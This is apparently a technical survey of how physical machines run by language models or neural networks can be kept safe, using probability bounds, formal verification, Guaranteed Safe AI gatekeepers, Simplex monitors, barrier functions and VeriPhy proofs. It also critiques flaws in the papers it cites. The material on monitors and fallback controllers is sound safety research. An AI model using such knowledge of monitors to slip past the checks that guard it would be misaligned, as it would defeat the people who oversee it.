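Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold on a given task. The simplest bound in Bensalem and colleagues needs only these three numbers:

P(all three hold) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If the layers succeed with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.98, they fail on 1, 5 and 2 percent of tasks. In the worst case, these failures never occur on the same task, so they affect 8 percent of tasks, and the probability that every layer succeeds is at least 0.92.

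The chain rule of probability gives an exact value:

P(all three hold) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

Here p_O|U is the probability that the operational guarantee holds on tasks where the user guarantee held, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional guarantee holds on tasks where the user and operational guarantees both held. If these conditional probabilities are 0.95 and 0.98, the product is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.922.

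The two results are close, but the 0.95 means something different in each. In the sum, it is the operational layer's success rate over all tasks, and in the product, it is the rate over tasks with a sound plan. This conditional rate may be higher if the user layer removes plans that would have caused problems in lower layers. The product does not require the layers to fail independently, but engineers have to measure each layer on the tasks where the earlier layers succeeded.

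A figure of 92 percent per task is poor for a machine that works all day. If tasks are independent, the chance that every guarantee holds is 44 percent over ten tasks and less than 2 percent over fifty. Without independence, the guaranteed minimum falls by 8 percentage points per task, to 20 percent after ten tasks and zero after thirteen. To have a 99 percent chance of getting through a year without a failure, a robot that does 20 tasks a day can fail on only about 1.4 tasks in a million. An 8 percent failure rate is more than 50,000 times higher, although not every failure here is an injury, since forgetting the water also counts.

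In their numerical example, Bensalem and colleagues use 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which gives a bound of 0.77. They describe these inputs as illustrative but grounded in published results. The support is weak for the operational layer, where the cited evidence is a test of whether language models detect questions outside their assigned topic, a very different task from detecting that a room is restricted.

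The paper also wrongly presents one of its formulas as another lower bound. The formula takes the simple bound and adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. This gives an upper bound, because it leaves out the correction for tasks on which all three layers fail. In the paper's own table, the result is 0.830, above the supposedly exact value of 0.826.

The chain rule is also exact, but it gives 0.857 in the same table. Two exact calculations of one quantity cannot differ, so the inputs must conflict. The 0.826 comes from assuming that the user and operational layers fail together on 2 percent of tasks, but the conditional probability used to get 0.857 implies 4.3 percent. The simple bound and the chain rule are still correct, but the example shows how easily separately chosen estimates can contradict each other. A real certificate would need a check for this.

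### Why the probabilities are hard to measure

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet supply these probabilities reliably for a machine run by a language model. Standard statistics assume independent trials, but each step a language model takes depends on what is already in its context, so one misunderstanding can affect a whole session. If a robot completes 300 independent tasks without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent. If the tasks instead come from ten independent sessions, in each of which all thirty tasks succeed or fail together, there are only ten trials, and the bound rises to 26 percent. Statisticians have methods for some kinds of dependence, but according to the paper nobody has extended them to several different layers at once.

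Uncertainty also grows when engineers combine estimates. If each of the three probabilities in the earlier example has a margin of error of two percentage points, their product could be from 0.866 to 0.97. If each range has 95 percent confidence, confidence that all three ranges are correct may be as low as 85 percent.

The figures also go out of date, because furniture and routines change and the model may produce kinds of plan that did not appear in testing. Bensalem and colleagues want robust contracts, in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee in proportion instead of voiding it. This could work for quantities such as speed, where being 2 percent over a limit has a clear meaning, but there is no comparable measure for the meaning of plans. For example, "bring water if she is asleep" and "bring water unless she is asleep" differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

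Replacing the language model disrupts the probability bounds most. The contracts stay the same, but engineers have to measure the probabilities again from new runs because those measured on the old model no longer apply. Proofs about the layers beneath can remain valid.

### Chained layers and redundant layers

The remaining obstacle for Bensalem and colleagues is that several layers may use the same language model, so one flaw could make them fail together. This would make the calculated figure too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on how the layers are arranged.

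In the care robot's bounds, the layers form a chain, so a single failure breaks the overall guarantee. Redundant layers are meant to catch each other's errors, so harm occurs only if all of them fail. For example, a planner might write a dangerous plan on 1 percent of tasks, and two reviewing models might miss 5 percent and 2 percent of dangerous plans. The table applies these three failure rates to both arrangements.

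| How the failures overlap | Chained: harm if any layer fails | Redundant: harm only if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 8% | 0% |
| They are independent | 7.8% | 0.001% |
| They coincide as much as possible | 5% | 1% |

For chained layers, assuming independence overstates the risk when failures are shared, because several failures on one task spoil only that task. Here the overstatement is less than three percentage points. For redundant layers, multiplying the failure rates can understate the risk by a factor of 1,000 in the extreme case where the failures overlap completely. Even if only one task in a thousand has wording that misleads all three models, harm occurs on at least 0.1 percent of tasks, 100 times the figure for independent failures.

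Bensalem and colleagues mix up the two cases when they warn that a higher rate of shared failure increases the true risk to the system. This is true of redundant layers, but in their chain, more shared failure lowers the risk if each layer's own failure rate stays fixed. Most real machines contain both arrangements. A single error in the user layer can send the care robot into the wrong room, but a bad plan can make it hit a wall only if the functional layer also fails. Engineers therefore have to work out which combination of failures would cause each harm.

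The paper suggests two ways to reduce the overlap. One is to base the functional layer on a model of the robot's physics that shares nothing with the language model. The other is to use different language models in different layers. This helps less because leading models learn from much of the same data and every layer processes the same plan.

### How much testing a low failure rate needs

If a system fails at a constant rate and runs for T hours without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour with 95 percent confidence. Demonstrating a rate ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many failure-free hours.

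| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One machine running nonstop | 1,000 machines running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Civil aviation's usual target for failures that would destroy an aircraft is one in a billion. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish rates this low. Running several independently written versions of the program does not solve the problem, because the calculation then depends on the versions failing independently, and demonstrating that would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

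Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat probability as a degree of belief that evidence updates. Someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program and then sees it run for t hours without failure should give it only about an even chance of running another t hours without failure. On that evidence alone, they would need to see it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of doing so for another billion.

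Frequent updates further limit how much operating time each version of a language model can accumulate. A model that runs continuously on 1,000 robots for six months accumulates about 4.4 million hours. With no failures, this would support a failure rate of about 7 in 10 million per hour, and replacing the model would restart the count. Testing can therefore support claims of moderate reliability, but a claim of one failure in a billion hours must rest mostly on other evidence, such as proofs about simpler parts of the machine.

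### From an instruction to a formula

Engineers can express the user's constraints as logical formulas and have a program check every plan against them, instead of estimating how often bad plans get through. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) takes this approach. The user describes the task in a structured format and gives the constraints in English. A language model translates the constraints into first-order logic, for conditions such as "the block must be clear before the arm picks it up", or linear temporal logic, for conditions on the order of events. A human expert reviews each formula, and the model tries again until the expert approves it.

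The language model then writes a plan, and conventional verification software checks it against the formulas. If the plan fails, the model receives a message naming the faulty step and the constraint it violated. This repeats until a plan passes or the system reaches its attempt limit, which was 20 in the main tests. If the model's word probabilities suggest low confidence, another component first divides the goal into smaller ones.

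In one example, a driver starts in city A and must reach cities F and G, with the constraint "You should have been to C and D before you go to G". The model's first plan went through C but missed D. The software rejected it, and the next plan detoured to D before going to G.

The formula for this constraint was G(¬g U (c ∧ d)), where g, c and d mean that the driver has already reached cities G, C and D. The capital G in the formula means "at all times", and U means "until". The formula requires that the driver not reach city G until both C and D have been visited. But "until" in this logic also requires the awaited event to happen, in this case the visits to C and D, so the formula would reject a short trip from A to B that never goes near G, although the English sentence allows it. This makes no difference in the example, where G is one of the destinations, and the error makes the formula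 too strict rather than too permissive. A similar error that made a formula too permissive could let a dangerous plan through with a valid proof. The reviewer is therefore part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to apply but that the proof does not check.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 50 block-stacking problems with 5 to 13 blocks and 50 navigation problems with 7 to 15 cities. They used GPT-4o for both sets and also tested GPT-3.5-turbo on the block problems. The full system solved more problems than any of three reduced versions. With only one attempt, the models almost never solved the larger block problems. Telling the model why a plan had failed worked better than just reporting the failure, and allowing more attempts led to more successes. The full system still solved fewer problems as the number of blocks rose. Both models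 are now old, so current ones would probably succeed more often.

Any plan the system releases is guaranteed to satisfy the approved formulas, whatever the success rate, but the system may run out of attempts and release nothing. A care robot would therefore miss some visits in which it would otherwise have acted wrongly, which may be the better failure if a person is available to take over.

Xu and colleagues also had a real six-jointed robot arm carry out a verified plan. The checker represents facts such as "block 2 is on block 3", but not weight, friction or grip strength, so the arm could follow a verified plan correctly and still drop a block. Xu and colleagues describe their method as "end-to-end assurance", but the proof covers only the steps from the approved formula to the plan. It does not cover the translation of the instruction into a formula or the arm's physical motion.

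There is even less evidence for such checks on connected physical devices. *SafeOrchestrate* (2026) describes a system that checks a language model's commands while it coordinates several devices. The system was more reliable than a language model alone, especially on tasks that involve several devices or wait for an event. But most of the test tasks had no safety constraints, so only one worked example shows that the system enforces them.

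A plan that satisfies its formulas can still disturb the control loops beneath it. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) calls limiting the model's error the "load-bearing requirement" for physical systems. It adds that researchers have hardly analysed what happens to stability when a language model switches a machine between control modes. Even if two controllers are each stable on their own, switching between them at the wrong moments can produce growing oscillations.

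### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a larger proposal of the same kind, for AI systems in general and especially for highly autonomous ones. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

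For the care robot, the world model would have to include how residents move and how the robot's arm responds to contact. The specification might limit the chance of an injury to one in a million per day, and the verifier would have to prove that the controller stays within that limit in every situation the model allows. Bensalem and colleagues measure how often each layer works and combine the results. Here the probability is instead derived from a proof about a model, so evidence is needed to show that the model is right.

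The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports this idea with a £59 million programme that runs from 2024 to the end of 2027. The programme was originally meant to show that advanced AI could control valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees. It was also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers", which would block any output that lacked such a guarantee.

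The programme has since moved away from physical machines. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that he had stopped a planned strand of machine-learning research shortly before applications closed because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that strand into tools for writing and checking proofs.

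ARIA then dropped its planned second funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, advances in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. Existing projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. A funding call that closed in July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them.

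Nora Ammann has taken over as director. Her programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, still lists robots, medical devices and power grids as possible applications once the tools mature. It describes one design that combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and certifies the behaviour of all three together. But for now, the programme is not producing the physical demonstrations that would have tested the original proposal most directly.

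The effort of proof used to be one of the strongest objections. Ammann concedes that this effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, but expects AI to change that. Finding a certificate can be very hard even when checking it is easy, so an untrusted AI can do the search while a small, trusted program checks the result. Some evidence already supports this. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, reports that an AI agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. However, safe behaviour around frail people lacks the exact specification that arithmetic has.

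The objection about world models is harder to answer. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argued that proofs about AI in the physical world could at best cover rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods. Ammann's programme responds by allowing for uncertainty within the model, including cases where nobody can assign a single probability. The plan also includes checking, while the machine is running, whether observations still fit the model. This should help when the model's error shows up in the sensor data early enough to act, but it would not help when, for example, the camera misses a puddle.

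Specifications raise a similar problem, and Ammann largely agrees with the critics about it. She writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, people place more of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and have to examine both carefully. The programme funds work on tools that would show reviewers hidden assumptions and awkward cases, and on ways for affected people to decide which risks are acceptable. Both are still research goals. A simple tool of the first kind could list trips that the driving formula wrongly forbids, which could have caught the error in SafePilot's example.

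Another objection is that a gatekeeper protects nobody if developers choose not to use it. ARIA's programme has partly conceded this. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, and has shifted the aim towards making society more resilient. Even a willing regulator would need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the machine in question. Ammann lists this among the problems still to solve.

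## Switching from a learned controller to a simpler one

Engineers can protect a machine from its learned controller without proving anything about it, as long as a simpler controller can always take over in time. Lui Sha and colleagues proposed this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in 1994 for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines. It is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates and overriding it when it is about to become unsafe. Zheng and colleagues describe a monitor and fallback controller that follow this design.

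### When to switch

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while it can still prevent harm. Suppose a robot is rolling toward a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs half a metre to stop. If the monitor waits until the robot is 0.3 metres from the wall, no controller can prevent the collision. The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback can prevent harm. This robot's state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v, and the state is recoverable if d is at least v²/(2b), where b is the braking rate.

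Because the monitor runs only at intervals, it should switch to the simpler controller unless every state the robot could reach by the next check is recoverable. Suppose it runs every 0.1 seconds and finds the robot 0.55 metres from the wall, which is still recoverable. If the learned controller now accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, then by the next check the robot is moving at 1.1 metres per second and needs 0.605 metres to stop, but has only 0.445 left. To prevent this, the monitor should switch at about 0.71 metres. Zheng and colleagues point to real-time reachability as one basis for the decision, since it computes the possible future states within the time available.

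The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it did so as soon as the state was recoverable again, the two controllers might alternate rapidly, which can destabilise the machine. Designers therefore usually have the monitor wait until the state is well inside the recoverable set.

### A pendulum and a rover

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to two machines run by neural networks. On each machine, both controllers share one chip, which a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating systems, divides into two virtual machines with separate processor cores and memory. One virtual machine runs the neural network under Linux, and the design treats everything in it as untrustworthy. The other runs the monitor and the fallback, and only it can command the motors. Three of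 the paper's seven authors have financial ties to Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor.

The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller has to keep the rod upright by swinging the arm. The state consists of the angles of the rod and the arm and how fast each is changing. The fallback controller multiplies the errors in these four numbers by fixed gains to set the motor voltage.

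No exact formula gives the recoverable set, so Nesti and colleagues approximated it with an ellipsoid around the upright position. Their instability index is xᵀPx, where x is the list of four state errors and the matrix P determines the ellipsoid's shape. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 on the ellipsoid's surface. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds, switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1, and returns control to the network once the index drops below 0.1. A late output from the network can also trigger the switch.

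In the illustrated experiment, someone pushed the pendulum and the network drove it toward instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control. The paper describes its experiments as extensive but gives no number of pushes or success rate. In 10,000 timing measurements, the slowest round trip to the network took 3.976 milliseconds, just inside the 4-millisecond control period. The network had only 769 parameters, so a much larger one would need faster hardware or a slower control loop.

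The method for fitting the ellipsoid comes from established stability theory, but nobody has proved that the complete pendulum system is safe. The monitor tests the current state instead of predicting the next one, which saves time and computing resources, so a single bad command could in principle take the pendulum beyond recovery between two checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set and that the problem never occurred in their tests. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 percent, and found no state from which the fallback failed, though they note that such sampling cannot provide an absolute guarantee.

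The second machine is a wheeled rover that drives along a corridor. Its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, scans ten times a second, and software reduces each scan to the distances straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. As obstacles get closer, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1. If an obstacle is in the closest zone, the monitor stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. The researchers set these limits by experiment because the wheels slip on the corridor floor.

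| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | Commanded a constant speed near the maximum of 3 metres per second toward an obstacle | The zones slowed the rover in time |
| Sudden obstacle | Threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover | The monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds |
| Simulated attack | Doubled the network's speed command, to at most 2 metres per second | The monitor limited the speed, and the rover finished the 20-metre course without a safety stop |

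These tests support the design but prove nothing about other floors, loads or obstacles. The side zones are a particular weakness. The researchers kept them small because the corridor is only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused needless stops. They justified this partly by noting that the network's output cannot exceed 1 metre per second. The monitor therefore depends on the component it is supposed to guard against, and the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover coped in one run at 2 metres per second, but that does not show that the side zones would work at 3.

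The rover's trusted computing base is also much larger than the pendulum's. Its safe side runs a stripped-down Linux and ROS 2, a widely used messaging system for robots, which the researchers say sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Engineers can reduce the amount of software they must trust by generating the monitor from a proof or placing a veto outside software.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

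Handing over all control can be an excessive response to one bad command. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) presents a variant in which the safety layer first sends the violated constraints back to the learned planner and requests another action. It imposes its own action only if the second proposal also fails. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always satisfies the constraints, but the proof relies heavily on three assumptions: the checker never approves a bad action, the safety software operates within its validated conditions, and the safety layer always has a safe action that leads to a state where it has another one. The last assumption amounts to having a recoverable set.

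A control barrier function goes further and corrects the command directly. The engineer chooses a function h of the machine's state x so that the state is safe whenever h(x) ≥ 0. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may shrink, but the permitted rate of shrinking falls to zero as the margin runs out. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. If the proposed command satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it alone, and otherwise it picks the closest command that does.

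For example, suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres and u its speed toward the wall in metres per second. Then h = d − 0.5 and dh/dt = −u. With α(h) = h, the inequality becomes u ≤ d − 0.5. If the planner keeps requesting 0.8 metres per second, the filter responds as follows.

| Distance to wall (m) | Highest permitted speed (m/s) | Speed sent to the wheels (m/s) |
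|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The robot slows smoothly and never crosses the 0.5-metre line.

This simple version assumes that the wheels can follow any change in the permitted speed. A robot travelling at the limit of 2 metres per second, 2.5 metres from the wall, would have to brake at 2 metres per second squared to keep obeying the rule. If it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it violates the rule almost immediately. One remedy is to subtract the stopping distance from the margin, so that h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b). The states with h ≥ 0 are then those from which the robot can still stop before crossing the line, so they again form a recoverable set.

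Finding a suitable function is easy for one robot and one wall but can be very hard for complex machines. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes the general problem as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

### Delay and missed deadlines

A filter cannot change commands that the machine has already received. If a robot is 1.5 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 1 metre per second, and new commands take 0.3 seconds to act, it will be 1.2 metres away before the next command has any effect. The filter should therefore limit that command to 0.7 metres per second, rather than the 1.0 it would allow based on the current distance. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) applies the barrier condition to a predicted state in this way. The guarantee holds only if the commands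 already on their way are safe and the prediction error is small. With a larger error, the machine is only guaranteed to stay near the safe set.

Sensing also adds delay. An obstacle that appears just after one of the rover's LiDAR scans goes unmeasured for up to 100 milliseconds. In that time, the rover travels up to 0.1 metres at 1 metre per second, or 0.3 metres at 3 metres per second. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that conventional safety shields, programs that block unsafe actions, assume no delay between sensing and acting. The paper's alternative calculates the longest delay for which each state remains safe.

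These margins assume a known maximum delay, but a busy processor sometimes fails to finish a calculation on time. A common way to describe this is with a weakly-hard constraint, which limits how many deadlines a task may miss, for example no more than one in a row. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues calculate how far a machine can stray from its ideal path under such a constraint.

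In one example, a model race car's controller runs every 20 milliseconds. If a calculation misses its deadline, the scheduler ends it and sends a command of zero. The safety requirement is that the car's state, which combines sideways position and heading, stays within 0.01 of its ideal value. With at most one miss in a row, the calculated bound on the deviation is 0.0070, so the car is safe. With two in a row, the bound rises to 0.0169 and the proof fails. The car is stable in both cases, meaning that it eventually returns to its path, but it may hit something before it does. The bound is conservative, so a car that misses two deadlines in a row might still be safe.

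The same analysis can help engineers share a processor. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues found schedules that kept several controllers within their safety limits on a processor without enough capacity to run every task on time. The schedules worked because each controller could safely skip some of its runs. Security software can use up this slack. *REPOSE* (2026) notes that security checks can cause missed deadlines, and proposes running them only when a task behaves abnormally.

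Another option is to speed up the existing controller when danger is near, instead of replacing it. Wilson, Al Arafat and colleagues, in *Physics-Aware Mixed-Criticality Systems Design via End-to-End Verification of CPS*, simulated a race car whose controller took up to 130 milliseconds to respond, which made the car crash at high speed. When they cut the response time to 91 milliseconds whenever the car strayed too far from the centre line, it completed the track. It needed the faster mode for an average of only 1.5 seconds in each 100-second run. They tested one car on one simulated track and leave formal proofs for later work.

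### When the measurements are wrong

The calculations so far have used the robot's true distance from the wall, but a real monitor has only an estimate. If the estimate is never off by more than 0.2 metres, the engineer can subtract 0.2 metres from it before applying the rule. The robot then stops at a measured distance of 0.7 metres, so its true distance is at least 0.5 metres. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a paper on small drones with degraded satellite navigation, describes the general principle of tightening the constraint so that it holds even in the worst state consistent with the measurements.

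The maximum estimation error is hard to know. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) explains that when a neural network estimates the state, the error is an unknown function of the true state, whereas the standard robust method assumes a fixed bound. A bound large enough for the worst case can make the machine too cautious to be useful. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) uses a learned safety margin instead. In tests, this was less cautious and about as safe, but the evidence for the margin is experimental.

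No margin of this kind helps when perception misses an object completely, because there is then no distance to adjust.

One solution is to give the monitor a simpler perception method whose limits engineers can calculate. The rover's monitor uses LiDAR and ignores the camera for this reason, although Nesti and colleagues did not examine sensor faults. Perception Simplex, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, uses a conventional LiDAR algorithm that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + c, where k and c depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

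This condition limits the car's speed. Suppose k is 0.02 and c is 0.1 metres. The algorithm then detects a 0.5-metre-tall obstacle from 20 metres away, but a 0.2-metre-tall one from only 5 metres. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay can stop for the taller obstacle from about 43 kilometres per hour. To stop for the shorter one, it must be travelling at 18 kilometres per hour or less. The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is or where it will move.

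*Synergistic Simplex* is meant to reduce the resulting caution by letting the safety layer use some learned outputs, such as the position of lane markings. Bansal and colleagues classify lane detection as independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output. But the two can process the same sensor data, so a dirty or blinded sensor could disable both.

### Guards for self-driving cars

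In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that conventional guards work well only for some machines. A conventional guard can keep a drone inside a fixed region of airspace, because ordinary navigation equipment can measure the drone's position and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. A self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, pedestrians, signs and the road layout, and it usually does so with machine learning. A conventional program can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything on the car's map of its surroundings, but it won't detect a collision with a pedestrian who is missing from the map.

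The simplest guard avoids the problem by using a conventional collision detector that triggers emergency braking. However, Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. They acknowledge the counterargument that a last-second guard may not need to determine how a danger arose, because its only useful responses are braking and swerving. It still has to detect the danger and choose the right response.

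More sensors do not automatically solve this. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds the LiDAR system repeatedly switched its classification between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown". The software never established where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's method of combining sensor data particularly poor and say that newer methods are better, but nobody knows how to guarantee their behaviour.

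Their preferred design has several levels:

- A learned system drives the car, using several different perception systems to build one model of the surroundings.
- A second safety system checks planned actions against that model and intervenes early and gently.
- Conventional guards, which use no machine learning, act as the last resort.

For example, the driving system might classify an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The last-resort guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. The middle system could prevent the hard braking by changing lanes earlier. Nobody has to prove that the middle system is highly reliable, because it only has to keep emergency interventions rare enough for passengers and other drivers to tolerate, and testing can support that claim.

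The design still depends on the last-resort guards to catch whatever the learned systems miss, and these guards cannot catch a danger that conventional sensors cannot recognise. To address this, Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing driving into "micro-ODDs", narrow operational design domains that each have their own guard. Forward radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, and longer-range cameras with conventional image processing and speed control might suit a highway. Another component would have to recognise the current domain reliably. They consider this plausible because the task seems fairly simple, but they do not demonstrate it. They also suggest changing the task where possible, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle its own track so it no longer needs sophisticated perception.

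### A safety rating for a rule written with a language model

Factories already have reliability standards for protective systems, and some researchers are trying to make systems that use learned perception meet them. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a system that slows or stops a robot when a person comes close. They say it offers a path to Category 3, Performance Level d under the machinery standard ISO 13849, but do not claim certification.

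Performance Level d, the second-highest of five levels, requires the safety function to have an average probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. Category 3 requires a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function and the system detects the fault where reasonably practicable. Engineers normally calculate the rating from data such as component failure rates and the share of dangerous faults that the system detects. The rating measures how reliably a protective function performs its specified task.

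Huang and colleagues use a language model during design to interpret the standard and extract the quantities for a distance rule, which engineers are then meant to verify. The robot does not use the language model while it is running. Two identical computer boards process camera images independently and monitor each other, and either can stop the robot. In a test of 10,000 cycles across three scenes, the time from image to decision averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, depending on the scene. The longest time measured was 58 milliseconds, but the test does not rule out longer delays.

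The researchers also introduced faults. The system detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds. Detecting a sensor fault took about 2 seconds because the designers had set that threshold to avoid false alarms. Recovery from the most serious faults took about 40 seconds. The other board worked alone during that time, so a second fault could remove the protection.

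None of these results show that the distance rule is correct. The rule requires the separation between person and robot to be at least

v_max × T_stop + 1.5 × d_brake

where v_max is the highest speed at which the two can approach each other, T_stop is the delay before the stop signal, and d_brake is the robot's braking distance. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, while a person walks toward it at 1.6. With a delay of 58 milliseconds, the rule requires about 0.53 metres. But the robot takes another half-second to brake, and the person walks 0.8 metres in that time. A safe separation would be about 1.2 metres. At 0.53, the two meet while the robot is still moving at roughly 0.7 metres per second.

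The rule fails here because its braking term covers the robot's movement but leaves too little room for the person's. An engineer could find the mistake with a short calculation. Fault tests on the boards could not reveal it, because both boards would apply the same rule correctly.

Huang and colleagues also do not report how often the camera software misses a person. If both boards use the same detector, both could miss the same worker, perhaps because she is crouching behind a crate, even though every component is working as designed.

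## A proof from the physics of a robot to its machine code

Trying to prove the factory system's distance rule would have exposed its flaw, because the proof would have had to account for the person's movement while the robot brakes. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) starts from this kind of proof. Its tools take a mathematical model of a machine, with a proof that the model is safe, and an untrusted controller in any programming language. They produce a program that runs the controller and overrides its unsafe decisions, much like the Simplex architecture. The new part is a chain of machine-checked theorems connecting the program's machine code to the model of the machine's motion.

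### The robot and the wall

The main example is a small robot driving along a corridor towards an obstacle. The distance to the obstacle is d, the robot's top speed is V, and the controller runs at least once every ε seconds. Bohrer and colleagues describe the robot in differential dynamic logic, which suits systems where some quantities jump, such as the speed a controller picks, and others change continuously, such as distance. Platzer (2025) lists aircraft, cars, trains and robots among such systems in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*.

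The model repeats two phases:

1. Control: if d ≥ εV, the robot may choose any speed v from 0 to V. It may always choose to stop, which sets v to 0. In both cases a timer t restarts at 0.
2. Motion: the distance changes at the rate d′ = −v. This phase ends when t reaches ε, or earlier.

The safety theorem is

d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0 → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0

The asterisk means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that a robot that starts in front of the obstacle never drives through it. Because the model leaves the choice of speed open, the theorem covers every controller that obeys the rule.

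The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that every step preserves. While the robot moves, the useful one is

d ≥ v(ε − t)

The right-hand side is the distance the robot can still cover before the controller runs again. If the robot has just chosen to drive, then t = 0 and d ≥ εV ≥ εv, so the condition holds at the start. During the motion, both sides shrink at the same rate, v, so the condition still holds. Since t never exceeds ε, the right-hand side is never negative, so d is never negative either. If the robot has chosen to stop, v is 0 and d does not change.

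The test robot has a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a control delay of up to 220 milliseconds, so εV is 5.5 centimetres. At 6 centimetres, it may drive at full speed, which leaves it at least 0.5 centimetres away when the controller next runs, and then it has to stop. The rule is stricter than necessary because it always allows for the top speed. At 5 centimetres, the robot has to stop even if the untrusted controller commands only 10 centimetres per second, which would move it at most 2.2 centimetres before the controller runs again.

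KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, checks the proof. For models like this one, it can usually complete the proof automatically once an engineer supplies the invariants. The model makes the simplifying assumptions that speed changes take effect instantly and that the obstacle stands still.

### One monitor for the controller and one for the world

A computer can't run the model directly because "choose any speed" is not an instruction it can execute. VeriPhy therefore uses the model to check decisions made elsewhere. The technique comes from *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), which turns a proved model into formulas that a program can test while the machine operates.

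The first formula is the controller monitor. It compares the values before a decision with those after it, which carry a plus sign:

((d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0) and t⁺ = 0 and d⁺ = d

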